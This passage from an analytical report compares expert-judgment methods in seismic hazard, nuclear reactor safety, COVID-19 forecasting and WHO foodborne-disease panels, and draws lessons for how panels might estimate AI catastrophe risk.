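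Evaluators in a SSHAC Level 4 study first give their own assessment, then say what they think the whole community of informed specialists would conclude. The integrator wants the second answer. If one of five panel members holds a view that perhaps one specialist in a hundred shares, an equal average gives that view a weight of 1/5, while the SSHAC process can reduce it to 1/100.

The NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018) put less emphasis on counting opinions. Evaluators now have to cover the range of "technically defensible interpretations", and should leave out any they find indefensible rather than give them a small weight to be inclusive. Independent reviewers follow the work throughout and must approve it at the end.

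The guidelines also suggest showing evaluators early results only relative to a baseline, without their actual size. Otherwise, evaluators who know how much shaking a reactor design can withstand may drift towards an estimate below that limit. AI developers could easily copy this by not telling a panel whether its draft estimates cross the company's safety threshold.

Cooke and Goossens regard the original SSHAC aim as a census of expert opinion, in contrast to methods that test the experts. An accurate census will reproduce any mistake the whole field shares. Budnitz and colleagues had a different aim. Their test was whether separate groups following their guidance would get comparable results. Comparable results would have settled the dispute between Livermore and EPRI, but would not have shown that either group was right.

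### Would these roles suit experts on AI?

The first two roles would suit them. An AI company's employee could act as a resource expert and report unpublished test results without estimating the risk, which would limit the effect of any conflict of interest. A biologist who thinks hands-on skill is the main barrier to an attack could act as a proponent and debate a machine-learning researcher who thinks AI is removing that barrier. In the eight-week debate between AI sceptics and concerned experts, the organisers chose people for their strong opinions and then used their probability estimates, so the participants were both proponents and evaluators.

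Evaluators would be harder to find for an AI panel. A seismologist can learn enough to judge most theories of ground motion, but few people can judge both laboratory skills and tests of AI systems. An organiser could appoint different evaluators for each part of the risk, much as SSHAC studies separate the sources of earthquakes from the shaking they cause. The NRC guidelines make one person responsible for the technical links between such parts. This job would be demanding on an AI panel, since some of the worst dangers may span more than one field.

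It is also unclear whom the evaluators of AI risk should represent. The people who study it are self-selected, and one specialist in a hundred may have evidence that the others lack. Budnitz and colleagues partly address this by defining the informed community as one that has seen the same data and taken part in the same discussions as the panel. By that definition, a biologist with a new laboratory result should get a weight of 1/100 only if the other experts would still disagree after seeing it. If the result is secret, the integrator can only guess how they would react, so I would not reduce the specialist's weight.

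The committee hoped its results would stay valid for five to ten years. Estimates of AI risk may go out of date in months, so a Level 4 study could be obsolete soon after it appeared. It seems more practical to run a Level 3 exercise each year on the few most disputed questions and have one analyst update the other estimates between exercises.

### Predicted and actual accidents

Evidence against the estimate of 1 in 20,000 soon came from Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where one of the reactors partly melted in March 1979. US power reactors, excluding early prototypes, had by then operated for roughly 500 reactor-years. If the true rate was 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of a core melt by that date was 2.5 per cent. If it was 1 in 2,000, the chance was 22 per cent, so the accident was about nine times as likely at the higher rate.

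US reactors have since run for roughly another 4,500 reactor-years without a core melt. Over all 5,000 reactor-years, the chance of exactly one core melt is 19 per cent at the lower rate and 21 per cent at the higher, so the longer record hardly helps us choose between the two estimates, even though they differ tenfold. This calculation also assumes a constant rate, although operators and regulators changed a great deal after 1979.

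The worldwide record looks worse for the estimate. By the time of the Fukushima accident in 2011, the world's reactors had run for a total of about 14,500 years. At a rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, we would expect 0.7 severely damaged cores. There had been five: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. If the five were independent, the chance of at least that many would be about 0.1 per cent. But a single tsunami led to all three at Fukushima, so the five cores came from three separate accidents, and the chance of at least three is about 4 per cent. This suggests that 1 in 20,000 was too low for the world's reactors. It is much weaker evidence about the two American plants that Rasmussen's team studied, especially as the Chernobyl reactor had a very different design.

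We can learn more from how the accidents happened. At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. The Reactor Safety Study had identified small leaks and human error as important dangers. But it mostly covered tasks that operators might fail to carry out, and included little about what they might do under a mistaken belief.

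At Fukushima, an earthquake cut off the outside power supply, and the tsunami then flooded the backup generators and electrical equipment. Risk estimates that overlook a shared cause like this can be far too low. Suppose a plant has three generators, and each has a 1 in 50 chance of failing when needed. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in 125,000 power cuts. If one power cut in a hundred comes with a flood that disables all three, the chance of losing them together is about 1 in 100. A mechanic could be exactly right about each generator's reliability, and the plant's owners could still miss this risk unless someone also asked an expert on tsunamis.

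### Are estimates of rare accidents ever valid?

In *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, Rae and Alexander (2017) argue that nobody has shown that experts can accurately estimate the risk of major accidents. They accept that experts may be better than other people at predicting well-understood physical processes, such as how a fire spreads. But people become good at forecasting by finding out whether they were right, and someone who estimates the chance of a once-in-20,000-years accident never finds out. In one experiment they cite, insurance underwriters judged risks of death only slightly better than the public did, although they regularly worked with such figures.

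More elaborate methods have not solved the problem. Rae and Alexander cite a review that found more than thirty papers using expert opinions in Bayesian networks to study shipping accidents. Most claimed this made the estimates more objective or less biased, but none gave evidence that it made them more accurate. Rae and Alexander worry most that an impressive procedure makes people more confident in a number without improving it.

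A regulator could easily mistake confidence in the SSHAC process for evidence that the final figure is right. The NRC expects higher-level studies to provide more "regulatory assurance", meaning confidence that the analysts have properly considered the available knowledge. But it accepts that no quantitative test can prove that they have captured the full range of defensible views.

The estimates could still be right despite the lack of proof. In the fallout study, four of the seven panels were acceptably calibrated, with their experts weighted equally, on questions whose answers the analysts could check. Tests like this can support parts of a risk estimate, but not the list of scenarios or the assumptions about how failures are linked, which are the parts that failed at Fukushima.

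Defenders of reactor risk analysis reply that it is useful for finding weaknesses even if its estimates of total risk are wrong. The Reactor Safety Study drew attention to small leaks when regulators were concentrating on breaks in the largest pipes, and the accident at Three Mile Island later began with a small leak. Engineers can also confirm a weakness directly, for example by checking whether a backup generator stands below the likely flood level, but they can't confirm a probability of 1 in 20,000 by inspecting a plant.

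This is a good reason to do the analysis, but it doesn't justify using the total to declare a plant safe. Analysts will also miss any weaknesses they left out of the model, and may rank the others in the wrong order if the probability estimates are poor. Rae and Alexander would probably accept much of the defenders' argument, because they want experts to describe the sources of risk and the quality of the evidence. The two sides disagree mainly about how much to trust the final number.

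For AI, the defenders' argument supports asking specialists which safeguards depend on the same thing. If a company's release decision, access controls and monitoring all rely on one test of what a model can do, an error in that test could undermine all three. Engineers can look for such an error without first agreeing on the probability of a catastrophe.

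## How has expert judgment performed in epidemics and public health?

Epidemiologists can check many of their forecasts within weeks, so their field has a much longer record than volcanology or nuclear safety. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a simple combination of many forecasts was more reliable than almost any single expert or model, but it often missed the moment when an outbreak began to grow or shrink. The World Health Organization (WHO) has also divided one large question among specialists, much as AI risk seems to require, though nobody can check most of the answers.

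### Weekly surveys in early 2020

When the first COVID-19 cases appeared in the United States, there were no large public forecasting models. In *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, McAndrew and Reich (2022) describe surveying infectious disease modellers 13 times between February and May 2020. Of the 72 experts they approached, 41 took part, and about 19 answered in a typical week. They averaged the experts' probability distributions with equal weights.

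In mid-March, when fewer than 100 Americans had died, the panel gave about a 45 per cent chance of more than 250,000 deaths by the end of the year. The count reached about 337,000. A model the federal government used in late March predicted 81,000. The panel's range included the eventual number all five times it answered this question, although its middle estimates were too low. The forecasts were a valuable warning for an official deciding how seriously to take the threat.

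The panel did less well at first on a seemingly easier question, the number of confirmed cases by the end of the same week. In the first four surveys, its middle estimate was on average 51 per cent too low. In the other nine, the average error was 2.5 per cent, but overestimates and underestimates cancel out in that average. McAndrew and Reich note that accuracy improved after they began giving the experts weekly feedback. The task had probably also become easier, because cases were no longer multiplying every few days.

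All 13 of the panel's 90 per cent ranges for weekly cases contained the true count. Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021), in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, point out that the 80 per cent ranges did worse. The 80 per cent range for 22 March ended at 24,180 cases, but the true count was 33,404. For 29 March, the true count was higher than 15 of the 18 experts had thought possible. The wider ranges therefore seem to have succeeded in the worst weeks because a few experts gave very high answers. Averaging whole distributions kept those answers in the forecast, while taking the median of the experts' ranges would have dropped them.

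On questions with known answers, the combined forecast ranked in the top half of all forecasts 36 times out of 44. It was rarely the best, but nobody could have picked the best expert in advance. Weighting experts by their past accuracy did not significantly improve it, because their accuracy varied too much from survey to survey.

The experts also estimated what share of all infections had shown up as confirmed cases. Their middle estimates were between 6 and 16 per cent, which agreed with the computer models of the time. But three of four studies a year later found far more infections, and for early March 2020 the original estimates of total infections appear to have been 100 to 1,000 times too low. McAndrew and Reich suggest that the experts may have relied on the early models, in which case their agreement with those models provided little independent evidence. AI specialists who rely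 on the same test results could share an error in the same way.

### Experts against the public

In April 2020, Recchia and colleagues asked 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the public four questions. For each question, respondents gave a best estimate and a range they thought had a 75 per cent chance of containing the answer.

| Question | Outcome | Experts' median | Public's median | Experts' ranges that contained it | Public's ranges that contained it |
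|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths by the end of 2020 | 75,346 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 36 per cent | 10 per cent |
| UK infections by the end of 2020 | 6.4 million | 4 million | 250,000 | 40 per cent | 8 per cent |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 4.6 | 10 | 50 | 42 per cent | 10 per cent |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 40 | 57 per cent | 20 per cent |

The experts clearly knew more than the public, and they still did better when compared with only its most numerate quarter. But they were badly overconfident. The survey may exaggerate their overconfidence, since people gave their best estimate before their range, while the IDEA protocol puts the range first. The experts were also volunteers from social media, and included 65 statisticians but only 19 epidemiologists. All the outcomes except the first are themselves estimates.

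There is less evidence on how the experts compared with practised generalists. In early May 2020, McAndrew and Reich's panel expected a median of 256,000 American deaths by the end of the year, and forecasters on Metaculus expected 197,000. Both groups' ranges included the outcome, and the experts were closer. But Recchia and colleagues cite a comparison in which Metaculus forecasters seem to have beaten infectious-disease modellers on several questions.

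Experts sometimes err towards pessimism. During the 2014 Ebola outbreak, only 37 per cent of published forecasts came within 50 per cent of the actual number of deaths, and outcomes were generally less severe than experts had predicted. Four of seven best-case forecasts were still too high. But scaling down experts' COVID-19 forecasts on the basis of Ebola would have made them less accurate. This is a reason not to apply a standard correction to experts' estimates of AI risk, whether one suspects the experts of optimism or pessimism.

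### The Forecast Hub

From April 2020, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and a university laboratory used the COVID-19 Forecast Hub to collect weekly forecasts from research groups, companies and individuals. Nearly all the contributors used computer models, but these also contained a good deal of judgment, because the contributors had to decide which data to trust and what to assume about how people would behave. The Hub combined the forecasts into one, called an ensemble.

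Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, scored 79 weeks of forecasts of deaths one to four weeks ahead. Their measure of error penalises both wide ranges and ranges that miss the actual number of deaths. By this measure, the ensemble, which combined forecasts from individual models, had 39 per cent less error than a baseline forecast that deaths would stay at their latest level. Nine of the 26 individual models did no better than the baseline. The ensemble's 95 per cent ranges contained the actual number of deaths 90 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for the worst model.

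The best individual model had only slightly more error than the ensemble. The ensemble's main advantage was that using it didn't require knowing beforehand which model would be best. Every model, including the ensemble, gave the best forecast for some place and week. The ensemble did so least often, but it was the only model to rank in the top half more than three-quarters of the time.

The ensemble was much less dependable when the trend changed. It usually predicted too few deaths while they were rising and too many while they were falling. In some of the sharpest waves, including those in North Dakota and Florida, its 95 per cent ranges contained the actual number of deaths less than 80 per cent of the time. Across the models, forecasts four weeks ahead had about 76 per cent more error than forecasts one week ahead. This is discouraging for AI risk, where the main question is whether a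 long period without a catastrophe is about to end.

### Should recent winners count for more?

The Hub's organisers also tested whether to give more weight to models with good recent scores. In *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*, Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022) compared a median of all models, treated equally, with a "trained" ensemble that used the ten models with the best scores over the previous 12 weeks. The Hub had adopted the equal median in July 2020 because software errors and other faults occasionally produced wild forecasts that distorted the mean.

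In a test from May 2021 to March 2022, the trained ensemble was better for American deaths and worse for American cases. Deaths follow cases, so a model that handles this link well can stay accurate for months. For cases, the best model kept changing. In July 2021, only one model predicted rapid growth at the start of the Delta wave. The trained ensemble gave that model more weight as its scores improved, but the model then predicted continued growth as the wave faded, and within weeks it had gone from best to worst. Something similar happened with another model during the Omicron wave. Limiting any one model to 20 or 30 per cent of the weight would have made the case forecasts much better.

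An equally weighted median would have made little use of the lone model in July either, because it ignores outliers whether they are mistakes or correct early warnings. As with the earlier panel in which four experts said 0.1 per cent and one said 20, someone would have had to ask why the outlier differed. A panel on AI risk will not get new results every week to help it decide whether an outlier is right.

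In Europe, the trained ensemble was worse for both cases and deaths. About half of the European models covered only a few countries, so often only a few of the ten best models overall had forecast a given country. A panel of AI specialists would have similar gaps, because a virologist may skip every question about networks. If the organiser picks the ten best scorers across the whole panel, some questions may have only one or two answers. Ray and colleagues suggest setting weights separately for groups of places that the same forecasters cover, which is close to having a separate panel for each field.

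More recent results for influenza are also mixed. Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, tried six ways of training an ensemble on three seasons of American hospital admissions. At least one beat the equally weighted median every season, but it was not always the same one. These are the errors of two of the six for the whole country, where 1 is the error of the equally weighted median and lower is better:

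| Training method | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, weighted on six weeks of scores | 0.97 | 0.91 | 1.08 |
| Mean, weighted on two weeks of scores | 2.32 | 0.99 | 0.80 |

The method that did best in the last season did more than twice as badly as the simple median two years earlier. With six methods to choose from, one will often do best by luck. Frutos and colleagues conclude that the equally weighted median may be the best choice for now.

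### More than a hundred panels on unsafe food

Most germs that spread through food also spread through water, animals or other people, and in much of the world there is little data on which route matters most. In 2013 and 2014, WHO asked experts to estimate how much each route contributes, using Cooke's classical model. The study covered 19 hazards, from salmonella to lead, in 14 regions (Hald, Aspinall and colleagues, 2016, *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food*).

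Nobody is an expert on both norovirus in Europe and lead poisoning in Asia, so the organisers divided the panels by hazard. For ten hazards, a single panel covered every region. For the other nine, each region had its own panel, and experts joined the panels for the regions they knew. The organisers contacted 299 people and got usable answers from 72, many of whom sat on several panels. They did not select people on publications alone, because that would have excluded field workers and food-safety staff in developing countries.

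Each expert answered 10 to 12 seed questions by telephone, such as what share of its vegetables the most import-dependent region had imported in 2010. The experts then had four weeks to estimate the percentage of cases that came from each route. If an expert's middle estimates for a hazard added up to less than 90 or more than 110 per cent, the organisers asked the expert to revise them.

To combine the answers, a computer drew a value for each route from the panel's weighted distributions and rescaled the values to add up to 100 per cent. If it drew 60 for food, 30 for water and 30 for human contact, these became 50, 25 and 25. It repeated this 10,000 times for every hazard and region. Other specialists had estimated how much illness each hazard caused in total, and analysts multiplied the two sets of results to get the illness due to food. In the part of the Americas with the lowest mortality,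 food accounted for an estimated 73 per cent of campylobacter infections, with a range from 38 to 91 per cent, but 12 per cent of shigella infections.

Aspinall, Cooke and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation*, report that only four of the 72 experts (about 6 per cent) had a calibration score above 0.05, compared with 29 per cent in a group of earlier studies. They attribute the poor scores to the telephone interviews and the interviewers' inexperience. Experts who gave narrow ranges also tended to be worse calibrated, so giving more weight to confident experts would have been a mistake.

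Combining the experts' answers with equal weights brought calibration up to an acceptable level but made the ranges very wide, with an average information score of 0.51, compared with 1.56 for individual experts. Performance weighting raised the score to 1.14 while keeping calibration acceptable. On calibration and informativeness together, it did better than equal weighting in 69 per cent of 112 distinct panels, according to Aspinall and colleagues, or 62 per cent, according to Hald and colleagues. In the earlier studies it did so 97 per cent of the time. The 112 panels shared so many members that they amount to far fewer independent tests, and the analysts used the same seed questions to set the weights and to score the combined judgments.

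WHO has since repeated the exercise on a larger scale. *World Health Organization attribution of burden of foodborne diseases to transmission pathways* covers 29 hazards and draws on 146 experts. WHO announced the new estimates in June in *Unsafe food causes 866 million illnesses and 1.5 million deaths annually* (2026). The estimates use this kind of expert judgment where data are missing.

These studies are good evidence that an organisation can run many specialist panels at once and combine their answers, but much weaker evidence that the combined answers are right, because nobody has measured the true shares. Some errors are also easier to correct in this task than in estimating AI risk. If a panel gave every route twice its true share, rescaling the shares to add up to 100% would remove the error. If panels on AI gave twice the true values for the number of attempts, the chance of success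 and the harm from each success, the estimated total harm would be eight times too high. In both cases, panels that share members do not make independent errors, because one person's mistaken belief can affect many panels.

### Several models and one decision

Officials may have to choose between policies during an outbreak while the available models disagree. Shea, Borchering and colleagues (2023), in *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty*, treat this as a problem of expert judgment. Several groups model the same policies separately, discuss why their results differ, and then model the policies again. An analyst combines the second set of results for the officials. The procedure is like the IDEA protocol, with models in place of personal estimates.

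An invented example shows how this can help even if the models never agree. Suppose three models predict 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 infections if workplaces stay closed, and 5,000, 22,000 and 70,000 if they reopen. The predictions for each policy differ by a factor of 14 or more, but all three models predict fewer infections with workplaces closed. That is enough for an official who only wants to know which policy prevents more infections, but one planning hospital beds would need to settle the disagreement. The agreement could still be wrong if all three modeling groups assumed, say, that people would obey the closure.

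This procedure could fill a gap in current work on AI risk. In SaferAI's ransomware study, nine experts estimated the factors in a single model, so their disagreement could not show whether the model was badly built. Having two or three teams model the same attack separately would test that. It would cost more, and all the teams might still miss the same route to harm.

### People and models together

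People seem to predict some aspects of outbreaks better than models do. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* (2025) summarises three earlier comparisons, one on influenza and two on COVID-19. People tended to predict cases better in all three, but the combined models predicted deaths better in the two COVID-19 studies. A likely reason is that models can estimate future deaths from past cases, while future cases depend partly on new rules and changes in behaviour, which people may hear about before they affect the data.

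This is a good argument for using both people and computer models, and *Chimeric forecasting* (2022) sets out to combine their probabilities. Organisers could add AI forecasters to such a mixture and score them every week on the same questions as everyone else. The AI forecasters would help most if they made different mistakes from the people.

Forecasts of drug resistance take longer to check. *Quantifying uncertainty about future antimicrobial resistance* (Colson, Megiddo and colleagues, 2019) compared experts' forecasts for four European countries with those of statistical models, which have difficulty here because data are scarce and resistance spreads in complicated ways. The comparison cannot show which forecasts are right, but surveillance programmes still measure resistance, so analysts can score both later. An AI panel could check its forecasts of yearly ransomware attacks at a similar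 pace.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

Forecasts can also affect an epidemic, as Cramer and colleagues point out. If a warning persuades people to stay at home, cases fall and the warning looks exaggerated. One solution is to make a separate forecast for each policy. In May 2020, McAndrew and Reich's panel expected Texas to have 1,358 new cases a day in mid-June if it went on loosening its restrictions, and 825 if it did not. The state did loosen them, and the first forecast was 23 per cent too low. The second can't be scored because the policy it assumed was not followed, so the panel's most useful conclusion for the governor, that loosening the restrictions would raise cases by about 65 per cent, remains untested.

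It can even be unclear which forecast to score. The panel expected 554 cases a day in Washington state if every county reopened early and 332 if the early reopening did not go ahead. The state then reopened 25 of its 39 counties. McAndrew and Reich treated this as closer to the second case, which gave an error of 5 per cent. The first forecast would have given an error of 76 per cent. An AI panel would have the same problem if a company adopted half of a proposed safeguard.

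If a company tightens its safeguards after a panel's warning and no attack follows, the panel may have been wrong or may have prevented the attack. Epidemiologists can often learn more by comparing places that chose different policies, but a worldwide AI catastrophe would leave nothing to compare. The panel can at least record in advance what it expects to happen with and without the tighter safeguards, including some results that can be checked soon, such as how many testers get past them.
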